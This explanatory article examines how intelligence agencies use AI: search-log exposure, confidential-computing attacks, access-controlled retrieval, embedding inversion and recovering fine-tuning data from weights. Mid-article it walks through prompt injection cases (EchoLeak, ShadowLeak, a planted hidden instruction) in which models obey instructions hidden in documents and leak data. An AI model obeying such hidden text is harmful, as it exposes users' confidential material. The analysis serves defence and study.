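| the plant's region, winter test cancelled | The analyst suspects that the fault stopped a test |
| the plant's name, quality department, staff | Someone in that department matters |
| industrial inspection conference, Vienna, list of speakers | The agency may want to meet that person abroad |
| daily alert: job adverts for low-temperature seals near the plant | The interest will last |

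A graduate student might run any one of these searches, but when they all come from one account, the plant's security service can tell that the Americans know about the valves. Six people inside knew of the fault. If two of them learned of it only on 10 March, the date of the first search rules them out and leaves four. If two of those four went to the Vienna conference, the chance that each is the source has risen from one in six to one in two before the service has interviewed anyone. The conference search may have had nothing to do with a meeting, but checking two people takes little work.

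Gaps in the log are also useful. If the analyst's unit ran hundreds of searches on this plant but none on the factory that makes the missile's guidance system, the service can guess that the US knows little about that factory.

The analyst's searches reflect what the classified report said, even though the analyst copied none of it. Each entry is unclassified only if one ignores why the analyst typed it. This is the compilation problem again, but here the agency itself creates the revealing collection. Chatbots make the problem worse because people explain to them what they are trying to find out. An analyst who asks a tool like Osiris which employees would hear of a seal failure before the managers announced it has revealed the whole line of inquiry in one sentence.

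It is unknown whether the 2026 intruders saw any searches. The CIA has at times treated even the framework of its open-source work as secret. When a researcher asked for the charter of Open Source Works, the agency's in-house unit for analysing public information, the CIA would not confirm or deny that any such record existed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charter of Open Source Org is Classified, CIA Says*. Critics of secrecy found this absurd. The list above suggests that what such a unit searches for can be worth hiding, though it's less clear why its charter would be.

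### What purchases give away

Agencies also buy satellite pictures, company records and other data that people and firms leave behind, and a purchase can reveal as much as a search. A vendor who sells an agency daily pictures of one test range, for January only, learns which site interests the agency and when. The data can also be sensitive because it often describes private people. According to Nextgov, ODNI told the agencies in 2024 to develop safeguards for sensitive commercial data, following a report that they often relied on it.

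The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, disclosed a 2025 breach of the Acquisition Research Center, an unclassified website through which companies deal with agencies about contracts. SC Media's *US intelligence site breached* cites sources who said the intruders reached information on Digital Hammer, a CIA technology programme. The Washington Times (2025) described the programme as closely guarded work on open-source intelligence platforms, miniature sensors and hidden surveillance tools, focused on Chinese intelligence. Parts of it were unclassified. A foreign service could learn from the contract proposals which tools the CIA lacked and was willing to pay for.

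### Hiding the question

The most thorough defence is for the agency to buy or download a whole collection, send it through a one-way link to the classified side, and let analysts search the copy there. The vendor sees one large order but none of the analysts' searches. If the agency takes every customs record for a country, the vendor can't tell that it is interested in one plant's valves. The agency has to pay for storage and licences, and its copy goes out of date. Nobody can copy the whole of a social network, so the agency has to choose which parts to fetch, and that choice reveals its interests, though less precisely than individual searches would. The machine that fetches the data is also still on the internet, where an intruder can read the list of what it collects.

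Where analysts have to search live sites, they can hide real queries among false ones, but simple versions of this fail quickly. If software sends nine decoys with each real query, all chosen at random from 10,000 topics, an observer has one chance in ten of picking the real one on the first day. If the analyst returns to the same topic on the second day with nine new decoys, the chance that any decoy topic appears on both days is about 0.8 per cent, so a topic that appears twice is almost certainly the real one. Decoys have to be as persistent and plausible as the real interest, which means inventing several false investigations and keeping them up for months.

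Cryptographers have had a better answer, called private information retrieval, since 1995. Suppose two companies hold identical copies of a database of 1,000 records, and an analyst wants record 417. Her software picks about half the record numbers at random and sends that list to the first company. It sends the second company the same list, but with 417 removed if it was there and added if it wasn't. Each company combines the records on its list into a single block using exclusive or, an operation in which anything combined with itself cancels out. When the analyst's software combines the two blocks in the same way, every record on both lists cancels out, leaving record 417. Each company sees only a random list, so neither can tell from its own list which record she wanted.

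The scheme works only if the companies don't compare lists, and each has to read about half its database to answer one question. The companies must also install it, and the owner of a social network has no reason to do so. It suits a purchased database better than a web search, and no public evidence shows that intelligence agencies use it.

When an agency such as the CIA buys through a reseller, the vendor doesn't learn who the customer is but can still see what is being asked. The reseller knows who the customer is and what else it has ordered, so its files are a better target than any single vendor's. Spreading orders among several resellers limits the damage from one breach, but more people then know something about the agency's orders.

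### Confidential computing and the 2025 attacks

Unit 8200's problem was different because it wanted a foreign company to process its data as well as store it. Encrypting stored files is easy, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to work on them, and whoever controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, decrypts data only inside its own chip, and encrypts whatever it writes to memory outside the chip. The cloud company's administrators control everything else on the machine but see only encrypted data.

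The customer also needs proof that the protected area is genuine. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The customer checks the signature and the fingerprint, and only then sends the key that decrypts the data. This step is called attestation, and the other protections depend on it.

In autumn 2025, three groups of results showed how an attacker with physical access to the hardware could defeat the protection. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but Intel and AMD server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same scrambled block. By watching which blocks repeated while the processor was signing, the researchers worked out its secret attestation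 key. Their first attack, WireTap, worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory. A second, TEE.fail, extended the method to current memory and to AMD's chips, using less than $1,000 in parts. An attacker with a stolen key can forge proof of a protected area that does not exist, and the customer will send the data to an ordinary machine.

In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a circuit that cost about $50. It behaves normally while the computer starts up and checks its memory, and later redirects memory addresses. On the Intel systems they attacked, this made the processor decrypt protected data for the attacker's own program.

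Intel and AMD responded that their designs do not cover attackers with physical access to the hardware. That limit is reasonable for a bank worried about a remote hacker or a prying administrator, but serious for an intelligence agency, because the cloud company's technicians, and possibly the government of the country where the server is located, have physical access. A key taken from another genuine machine may also be enough for a TEE.fail attacker, who would then not need access to the customer's own. An agency would have to know which building its processor is in and trust the people guarding it, which is most of the assurance it would need to rent an ordinary server.

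Confidential computing would not have protected the Azure archive either. Microsoft's reviewers worked from storage totals, service records and the company's own emails, all of which the operator can still see when a customer uses confidential computing. Even if Unit 8200 had held the only keys to the files, Microsoft could still have disabled the subscriptions.

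## Letting a model read secret files without learning them: retrieval systems such as ChatDIA and Ask Sage

An agency that runs a model on its own isolated machines no longer has to hide its questions from a cloud company, but it still has to keep its staff out of each other's files. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, now runs Unstructured, which prepares files for AI systems. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), he gives the example of an Iraq analyst, who should not read reports from agents who cover Chinese military technology. If her AI assistant had learned everything the agency knows, she could ask it for the real names of the agency's sources in some Asian country, and "compartmentalization goes out the window". Retrieval avoids this if the software fetches only passages that the analyst is allowed to read.

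### What is public about ChatDIA and Ask Sage

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, runs a chatbot called ChatDIA on JWICS, the US network for Top Secret material. Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator* reports that Major General Robert Kinney, DIA's chief AI officer, called it the first such chatbot on that network. DIA released it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it in December.

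Kinney's published remarks don't name the model behind ChatDIA or make clear whether it searches DIA's files. *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, calls it an "AI gateway", which usually means a single entry point to one or more models. Kinney said there that his team was connecting "certain legacy datasets" through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format AI applications use to request data from other systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*, DIA is also updating ChatDIA to work with MCP and with agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as opening files or sending messages. If DIA was still connecting its older data in mid-2026, ChatDIA probably began with little access to it.

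More is public about Ask Sage, a commercial platform with 14,000 subscribing teams in 27 US government agencies, but most of it comes from the company. Ask Sage claims that its platform works on classified networks, controls access by classification label and never lets a model ingest customers' data. The public manuals describe a simpler product. According to Ask Sage's *Data Ingestion Guide*, users can label a dataset only as Unclassified or as Controlled Unclassified Information, the government's term for sensitive material below the Confidential level. Owners share a dataset by entering colleagues' email addresses, which is reasonable for a manual but does not replace a formal decision about who needs to know a secret. The classified versions may well have stricter controls.

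BigBear.ai, which bought Ask Sage in late 2025, sells a device that runs the platform on air-gapped networks handling material up to Top Secret compartmented. Intelligence Community News' *BigBear.ai launches expanded generative AI platform*, which reprints the company's announcement, also reports that BigBear.ai will stop using the Ask Sage name for Pentagon customers.

### From file to cited answer

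In German's example, the Iraq analyst is writing a report on US Navy ships in the Persian Gulf and wants the latest count. An embedding model has already converted each passage in her library's files into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the search works.

Suppose the software turns a passage that counts warships into (0.8, 0.6), a passage about fuel valves into (0.28, 0.96), and the analyst's question into (0.96, 0.28). To score a passage, it multiplies the passage's first number by the question's first number, multiplies the second numbers together, and adds the results. The warship passage scores 0.94 and the valve passage 0.54, so the warship passage ranks higher even if it shares no words with the question.

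The index stores each embedding beside its passage, the name of the source file and the file's access label, which gives its classification level and compartments. Microsoft's search service offers a commercial version of this in preview, which copies each document's sensitivity label into the index and enforces it when a query runs. But copied labels can go out of date. If a security officer removes someone from a compartment at noon and the index updates at midnight, that person has twelve more hours of access, so the software must check current approvals for every query.

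When the analyst asks her question, the software looks up her approvals, excludes every passage she isn't allowed to read, ranks the rest and pastes the best few into the model's input. The model writes an answer, and the software lists the passages it used. If she asks about Chinese missiles, she gets nothing back, because her library has no files on them and the model never trained on any.

Ask Sage's manuals could mislead a security officer. Customers pay for indexing with "training tokens", but the *Platform onboarding / cohort guide* explains that indexing does not retrain the model. The manuals also state that a dataset stores embeddings, not the original files. But the model can't read those embeddings, and the company says the platform adds excerpts of text to the question. The system must therefore keep the text of the passages somewhere, even if it discards the original PDF.

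### Why the filter comes before the search

If the software let the model read everything and checked only the finished answer, a secret could influence the answer without appearing in it. For example, a logistics officer without access to the missile-plant compartment might ask how many launches to expect from that missile force in January. Because the model had read the inspector's report, it would advise planning for fewer launches than usual. A filter would find nothing to remove, since the answer wouldn't mention the valves, the plant or the inspector.

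Some systems check permissions after the search but before the model reads anything. Auth0, which sells login and permission software, describes a design in which the application fetches relevant documents, checks which ones the user may view, and sends only those to the model. This keeps the secret out of the answer, but the number of results can still reveal information. If the search fetches the five nearest passages and four belong to the compartment, the officer gets one. A question about the same missile in hot weather returns five. By varying the question, the officer could work out which subjects have hidden files.

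Filtering before the search avoids this, because the officer always gets the five best passages among those he may read. The AI company DataRobot claims in *Introducing ACL Hydration* that its software returns only the embeddings a user may access, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers.

The strictest arrangement gives each compartment its own index, so a mistake in one filter can't expose the other compartments. The software then has to search several indexes and merge the results for anyone approved for more than one compartment.

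### An analyst cleared for two compartments out of three

A library about Iraq will rarely match one set of approvals. Suppose the analyst has a Top Secret clearance and belongs to two compartments, which can be called FERRY and LANTERN, but not to a third, ORCHARD. She asks what might threaten the Navy's ships in the Gulf this week, and the library holds four relevant files:

| File | Label | Can she read it? |
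|---|---|---|
| Fleet report: twelve US warships are in the Gulf | Secret | Yes |
| Satellite pictures: minelaying boats have left port | Top Secret, FERRY | Yes |
| Intercepted harbour radio: the boats took fuel for four days | Secret, LANTERN | Yes |
| A dock worker's report: where the boats are going | Top Secret, ORCHARD | No |

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force in the 1970s, wrote the standard mathematical rules for such cases. In their model, one label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. Under the rule of no reading up, the analyst can read a file only if her label dominates the file's. Her label dominates those of the first three files but not the fourth, because Top Secret clearance doesn't make up for a missing compartment.

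The other rule, no writing down, bars a session that has read secrets from writing anywhere with a lower label. Bell and LaPadula worried more about malicious software than about disloyal officers, who could leak secrets just by talking. A doctored program running under a cleared officer's account could open a secret file and copy it where others could read it. The rule blocks the copy whether or not the officer knows about it.

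The software labels the assistant's answer the same way, with the highest level among the files the model read and all their compartments. An answer based on the analyst's three files is Top Secret, FERRY and LANTERN. A colleague with Top Secret clearance and access only to the FERRY compartment may read the fleet report and the satellite report but not the answer. The analyst can't save the answer in a Secret folder, even if she wants to keep only the sentence about twelve warships.

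The safe label for that sentence covers everything the model read, including passages retrieved for earlier questions in the same chat, which the software normally feeds back to it. Although the sentence cites only the fleet report, other passages may have influenced its wording, as the advice about January launches shows, so labelling it Secret may not be enough. By the end of an afternoon, the chat's label may include every compartment the analyst has access to, and few colleagues can read the result. She can start a new session for each paragraph, so that each has its own label, or ask an authorised person to review a passage and lower its marking.

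The calculated label can also be too low. Under the compilation rule, three Secret files may together reveal something Top Secret, which a system cannot detect from their labels alone. Calculating a label is still far more workable than ODNI's default for models trained on secrets, because the label covers only a handful of passages.

### Turning an index back into text

An index stores each passage as a row of numbers, called an embedding, that a person can't read. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell showed that a program could often turn these numbers back into words. Their method, vec2text, guesses a text, runs the guess through the embedding model, compares the result with the stolen embedding, corrects the guess and repeats. It recovered 92% of short passages, about two dozen words each, exactly. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a re-examination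 of that work, the repeated correction overcame a limit of earlier single-step attacks, which could not reconstruct complete texts.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to newer commercial embedding models. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was the most vulnerable of the three models they compared. The attack recovered 47.4% of health-related texts and 24.5% of general instructions exactly from its embeddings, ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces.

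"The quality inspector says one batch of fuel valves leaks in hard frost" is 71 characters long, which is within the range Elaasar and Lopes tested. Agencies usually index longer passages, which are harder to recover word for word because the index represents more text with the same quantity of numbers. But an exact match is a stricter test than a spy needs, since a garbled reconstruction that kept "quality inspector" and "valves" would be enough to endanger the inspector. Elaasar and Lopes caution that they tested one version of one attack on selected texts, so their percentages don't estimate how much text could be recovered from an agency's index.

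Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that ALGEN, an attack from 2025, requires only a few leaked embeddings and the ability to query the embedding model. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked examples in advance. All the attacks surveyed in *Embedding Inference Attack* require either access to the embedding model or a set of texts paired with their embeddings. If an agency uses a commercial or open-weight embedding model, a foreign service can obtain the same one. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that combines related search results instead of treating each embedding alone, which would suit a report that the software has cut into ten neighbouring passages.

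The thief still has to get the index, but a system administrator or network intruder might manage that, particularly if the agency guards the original files closely and treats the index as a technical by-product. The index therefore needs the same classification and compartments as the files.

### Instructions hidden in files

Language models receive instructions and documents as one stream of text and can't reliably tell the two apart. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into a document that the model will read for someone else. For example, a foreign service could plant a file containing a line, invisible to human readers, that tells any AI system to include the contents of its other documents in its reply. If the system retrieves that file along with the satellite report, the model may follow the instruction.

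The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could obtain a company's internal data by sending one email. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), Copilot read the email while answering an unrelated question, followed its hidden instructions and put internal data into a web address in its answer. The office application then loaded that address automatically, sending the data to the attacker without a click from the victim. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and its safeguards on links. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known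 attacks on customers.

An access filter would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim was entitled to read both the email and the internal files. Bell and LaPadula's rule against reading up would not have stopped it either, since it allows a Top Secret session to read an unclassified email, which is how planted instructions get in. Kenneth Biba wrote a companion set of rules at MITRE in the 1970s that would forbid trusted programs to read less trustworthy material. An intelligence agency can hardly adopt that ban, since much of its work is reading its adversaries' messages.

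On an isolated network, the last step of EchoLeak would fail because nothing on the network can load an outside address. But an intercepted message with hidden instructions could still make an assistant copy ORCHARD material into a shared folder, where uncleared colleagues could read it, or leave the dock worker's warning out of a summary.

Agents give planted instructions more ways to send data out. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users had connected it to their Gmail and the web. A crafted email made the agent search the inbox and send what it found to the attacker's website. The request came from the servers running the agent, so monitoring software on the victim's computer or company network could miss it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every repeated test under controlled conditions.

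In DefenseScoop's *DIA's artificial intelligence chief envisions 'agent-to-agents' interactions that support military operations* (2026), Kinney says he wants an agent that manages intelligence collection to exchange messages with agents for operations, weapons fire, logistics and planning. He acknowledges that work on compliance and security remains. He would keep a person in charge of irreversible decisions, such as firing weapons. Passing a source's report to the wrong agent is also irreversible, because nobody can make the recipients forget it.

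### Enforcing labels outside the model

Since a model can be tricked, the most convincing defence is to surround it with an ordinary program that keeps a running label for everything the session has read and checks each action against that label. After the Iraq analyst's assistant has read FERRY and LANTERN files, the program refuses to send anything to a folder, person or agent that doesn't have both compartments. A hidden instruction can still make the model try, but the program blocks the attempt. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers built a similar experimental system called CaMeL.

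This is Bell and LaPadula's no-writing-down rule applied to AI, and it would slow Kinney's team of agents. Suppose the collection agent reads the dock worker's report and tries to tell the logistics agent to move minesweepers north by Thursday. That message carries the ORCHARD label, so a logistics agent without ORCHARD access can't receive it. A person has to approve a version that protects the dock worker, and each approval takes some of the time the agents were meant to save.

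DIA has described some of the controls this requires. Its chief information officer, E.P. Mathew, said the aim was "access to data by policy only", according to DefenseScoop's *How the Defense Intelligence Agency is fast-tracking data and AI modernization*, an article sponsored by the contractor GDIT. DIA tags, catalogues and encrypts every incoming dataset, grants access under central policies, and periodically rechecks users' credentials. The protection is meant to stay with data that leaves the main store, which helps with copied files. But a model's paraphrase is new text with no tag, so something has to work out a tag and attach it. Mathew also said DIA had lost about 22% of its specialist network and software engineers, who would presumably build such controls.

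### Encrypted indexes and logs

Ordinary encryption protects a stolen copy of the index, but it does not protect the embeddings during a search, when they are decrypted. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate similarity scores without decrypting anything, but it takes much more computation. Giving each compartment's index a separate key takes less computation than homomorphic encryption and limits a thief with one key to one compartment.

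Other defences alter the embeddings. Adding random noise makes reconstruction harder, but too much noise spoils the search. Another proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses this one, and the warship passage shows why. Multiplying its embedding (0.8, 0.6) by a secret 5 gives (4, 3). All the embeddings in this example originally had length 1, so an attacker can measure the new length, 5, and divide by it to recover the original.

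Logs help to catch what the filters miss. A useful log records who asked, which passages the software allowed, what the model read and where the answer went. If the inspector's report leaked, investigators could find every session that had used it. They could also notice an officer asking about subjects far from his job. But a log full of questions reveals an agency's interests as clearly as the search records in the 2026 breach might have. To reduce that risk, an agency could record file numbers and labels instead of full text and keep the log in a restricted compartment. Investigators would lose the exact wording but could still trace which files reached whom.

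### What the model never learns

Retrieval gives a model facts on request but doesn't make it an expert. An analyst who has read a thousand reports on Gulf ports knows that one source exaggerates, that a certain radio phrase means routine maintenance, and that boats always leave port before a holiday. There may be no single passage that states any of this. If she asks an assistant whether this week's departures are unusual, the model receives only the five passages that best match her question, which don't show what an ordinary week looks like. Fetching more passages helps only up to a point. Ask Sage warns customers that a model can process a limited amount per question and that overloaded datasets confuse it.

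Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former CIA analyst, told German that deciding how much information to give a model is "kind of a Catch-22", because a model given enough "knows too much" and one given too little can't do its job.

In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Army programme manager Brandon Stackpole proposes fine-tuning a model on classified libraries inside an air-gapped system, then requiring it to find and cite documents for every answer instead of relying on memory. Analysts could use the citations to check its claims, but the model could still draw on what it memorized in training. Stackpole relies on the air gap to ensure that "nothing leaks", but an air gap doesn't stop the model from revealing ORCHARD material to colleagues on the same network who aren't cleared for it.

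## Fine-tuning a public model: Defense Llama and what its changed weights reveal

Expertise that no single passage contains has to be trained into a model's weights. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, tried to do this for the US military with Defense Llama, which it announced in November 2024. The company fine-tuned Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, to help plan operations and find an adversary's weak points.

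According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the training material included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies that reflect the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict. Scale also trained the model to write in the style of ODNI reports. The announcement mentions no classified material, and the Pentagon publishes much of its doctrine.

A main reason for building Defense Llama was that commercial models refused questions about warfare, according to Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). Developers train their models to avoid such questions, and the models kept refusing after officials installed them on classified networks. Tadross said an officer who asks for help with an exercise and reads "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop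 closed. In his demonstration, another company's model refused to describe the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, while Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs on missiles, cyber attacks and armed groups.

Scale's engineers first trained the model on sample questions and answers. They then gave it feedback on tone by showing it the replies they would have preferred, and took many of the examples from the intelligence agencies' style guides.

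Tadross said that some users in the combatant commands, the military's regional and specialist headquarters, already had the model on "certain networks", but he would not say which. They could reach it only through Donovan, Scale's platform for government customers. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it worked. When The Intercept (2024) questioned an advertised answer about how to blow up a building, Scale replied that its marketing was not meant to represent the product's capabilities accurately. An undated product page, Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, offers "custom LLMs for defense", still built on Llama 3.

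### Nemotron and Reflection's Beam

When the Pentagon signed its classified-network agreements in May 2026, Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", Breaking Defense reported. Defense Llama had already been on some classified networks for at least 18 months, so the new part was probably dealing directly with companies that make open models, in this case Nvidia and Reflection.

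TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, a family of open-weight models for agents that carry out long tasks. Reflection had not released any model when it signed. Its first, Beam, came out on 5 October 2026, and *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release of the weights later that month. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) notes that, in Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from July that its maker had already replaced in August. Forlini mentions the company's Pentagon partnership but does not mention Beam running on any classified network.

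There is more evidence of Nemotron in use. In June 2026 Palantir launched a system that installs Nemotron in air-gapped government environments. Agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the results, including the weights that "encode their operational knowledge", according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said many of the company's US customers were already using the models, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*, but he did not say which networks the models ran on. ChatGPT and Grok are still the main closed models known to have taken over Claude's classified work.

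Palantir's system also collects records of how people use a model and trains the model further on them. A list of an analyst's searches can point to a source, and this system would turn analysts' questions into training data. Palantir advertises a "right to erasure", but as with any fine-tuning, removing a question from the weights would mean retraining from an earlier copy of the model.

Scale has also moved on to newer models. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (1 December 2026) describes fine-tuning a small, unnamed open model to write intelligence for a Pentagon customer. The company claims that the result outperforms systems built on the strongest commercial models at less than 1% of the cost. The model runs on portable devices that officers can use in the field without communications.

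### The case for open weights

An agency that holds a model's weights can change what the model refuses to do, which the Pentagon could not do with Claude. Scale trained one open model, Defense Llama, to refuse less. It trained another, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, to resist people who try to get dangerous help from it, which cut the model's score on Scale's own test of national security risks from 25.8 to 15.3 (lower is better). Such training is more valuable on an isolated network, which may lack the filters that a company runs around its commercial service.

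The agency can also keep the model. Anthropic could disable its latest models for every customer in June 2026, but nobody can disable a copy already on the agency's own machines. The licence may still impose conditions. Meta announced only on the day of Scale's launch that it was making Llama available to agencies working on national security.

The third attraction, and probably the weakest, is inspection. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says open source enhances safety and security because outsiders can look for flaws. They can test an open model as much as they like, but nobody can predict how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights, and a tampered model may pass every test. Nvidia says it is also open about Nemotron's training data, which would help more with what worries ODNI's John Beieler, namely what a model might already contain.

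Karp argues that a customer's private insights can end up in the weights of a closed model. This is a fair worry about a company that trains on its customers' data, but it doesn't apply to a frozen copy of a model on an isolated network. When an agency fine-tunes an open model, its insights also end up in the weights, but the agency owns the file that contains them.

Someone who steals that file can also download the model that the agency started from, and may have done so long before. Shortly before Scale's announcement, reports appeared that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama for possible military use.

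### Subtracting one model from the other

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in many small pushes, one for each batch of text. Call the public model's weights W0 and the fine-tuned model's W1. Then W1 is W0 plus all the pushes from the agency's data:

W1 = W0 + push₁ + push₂ + … + pushₙ

A thief who has only the fine-tuned weights, W1, can't easily separate the agency's contribution from Meta's earlier training. With Meta's original weights, W0, the thief can compute W1 − W0, which is the sum of the agency's training updates. The thief still doesn't have the individual updates.

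One way to work back to the items is to guess. Suppose a model had only two weights, and fine-tuning raised the first by 3 units and lowered the second by 4. The thief takes a candidate text about fuel valves that leak in frost, and calculates that training on it would push the weights by +2 and −3. A text about wheat prices would push them by +3 and +2. To score each text, the thief multiplies its pushes by the real changes and adds the results:

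- valves: (3 × 2) + (−4 × −3) = 18
- wheat: (3 × 3) + (−4 × 2) = 1

The valve text explains the change much better. A real model has billions of weights, but the arithmetic is the same.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a working method. John Morris had earlier led the work on turning search embeddings back into text. His team found that taking the highest-scoring texts works badly because they resemble one another. Their program, SELECT, instead adds texts one at a time so that their combined push points from W0 towards W1. In real training, the later pushes act on weights that have already moved. The thief doesn't have those intermediate weights, so SELECT approximates them by blending W0 and W1 in different proportions. It calculates pushes only for the model's last layer, which makes it practical to search millions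 of documents.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an old model with 355 million weights, on 10,000 news items that it had to sort into four topics. SELECT got the weights before and after, and a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that included none of the news items. It chose 1,000 passages, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. The researchers then trained a fresh model on those passages and measured how well it sorted news:

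| Training material | Accuracy on news topics |
|---|---|
| 1,000 passages with the highest individual scores | 48% |
| 1,000 random passages | 66% |
| 1,000 passages chosen by SELECT | 80% |
| The real training data | 88% |

SELECT also beat random choice on two other sorting tasks but fell well short of the real data. With a 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 trained on ordinary web text, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3. The real data lowered it to 2.0.

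These numbers show that SELECT finds good substitutes for the training data, but not that it finds the training data itself. In the Llama test, the chosen texts shared 85.0% of their vocabulary with the real ones, compared with 85.1% for random texts. The chosen texts were also hardly closer in meaning to the real documents than random texts were.

The method did get closer as Morris and colleagues put more of the real training documents into the pool. A public pool wouldn't normally contain classified reports, but a foreign service could write its own candidates. The missile plant's security service might draft one text about valves that leak in frost, another about a guidance system that fails in heat and a third about cracked fuel, and see which best explains the stolen model. It could also test a false report it had fed the Americans through a double agent, to learn whether they had taken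 it seriously. But the researchers didn't test candidates written for this purpose, and a single report among many thousands would change the weights very little.

### Reading the activations

A thief who has no idea what to guess can start by running both models on the same text and comparing their activations, the numbers that a model calculates at each layer as it processes the text. Unlike weights, activations change with every word.

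In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the seven originals they were based on, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Some of the fine-tuned models had learned invented facts, for example about baking cakes or an ancient type of concrete. Others had learned to give reckless financial advice, love cats, or hide a secret word. The researchers ran 10,000 passages of random web text through each fine-tuned model and its original, recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's.

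The passages had nothing to do with cakes or finance, but the average difference still pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. One technique converts the difference into the words it most resembles, which for the cake model included "culinary" and "masterful". Another scales up the difference and adds it back into the fine-tuned model while the model writes. When the researchers did this and asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced what looked like a baking manual.

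To measure how much this helps, they gave the results to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. A second AI model marked the answers from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher marks required specifics. With the activation results and five questions to each pair of models, the agent found the broad subject for 91% of the models and scored 4 or more for 30%. An agent that had fifty questions but no activation results found the broad subject for 39% and scored 4 or more for 1%. With the activation results and no questions, the agent found the broad subject for 82%.

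Minder and colleagues think this constant lean towards the training subject is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its errors by leaning towards cakes whatever it reads. When they removed the lean, the models got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three models they checked got better at predicting ordinary text.

Starting from a private intermediate model, so that a thief never has the exact starting point, would probably not hide much, at least when the last round of training covers a narrow subject. In a similar test, the researchers compared ten of the fine-tuned models with an earlier ancestor, a version the developer had not yet trained to hold conversations. The agent did about as well as it had with the exact starting point.

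### From the subject to exact facts

The activation method often recovers a subject but few details. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered much more with a simpler comparison that uses only the probabilities the two models give to each possible next word. They start both models with no text, or with an uninformative opening such as "The", and multiply the fine-tuned model's probability for each word by the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

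Suppose that after "The" the original model gives "weather" a probability of 2% and "valve" 0.1%. Fine-tuning leaves "weather" at 2% and raises "valve" to 1%, so the fine-tuned model would normally still produce "weather" twice as often. The method multiplies each word's new probability by the factor by which fine-tuning changed it. "Weather" then scores 2 × 1 = 2 and "valve" scores 1 × 10 = 10, so "valve" becomes five times as likely. The method repeats this for each word, and the text drifts towards what the fine-tuning added.

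Brzozowski and colleagues tried the method on 20 of the 2025 study's models trained on invented facts. An AI grader gave a mark of 4 only if the output contained at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms from the training documents. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, and its output included invented drug names, vote counts and measurements. The activation method averaged 2.4 on the same scale.

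The method also produced the name of Dr Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert whom nobody had meant to plant. Claude invented her while writing the training documents and used her repeatedly. For four of the five subjects, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents, and the method named her in about 30% of its outputs. For the fifth, the cakes, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the outputs, so how often a name appears in the documents does not reliably predict whether the method will reveal it.

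This may be the most worrying result in this research for an intelligence agency. Intelligence reports often repeat details that are incidental to their subject, such as a source's codename, the office that wrote the report or the usual description of how the source knows. A model that learns to write like the reports may learn those details too. If forty reports describe their source as an inspector with access to test results, that phrase could be easier to recover than anything the inspector said about valves.

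### Size, adapters and dilution

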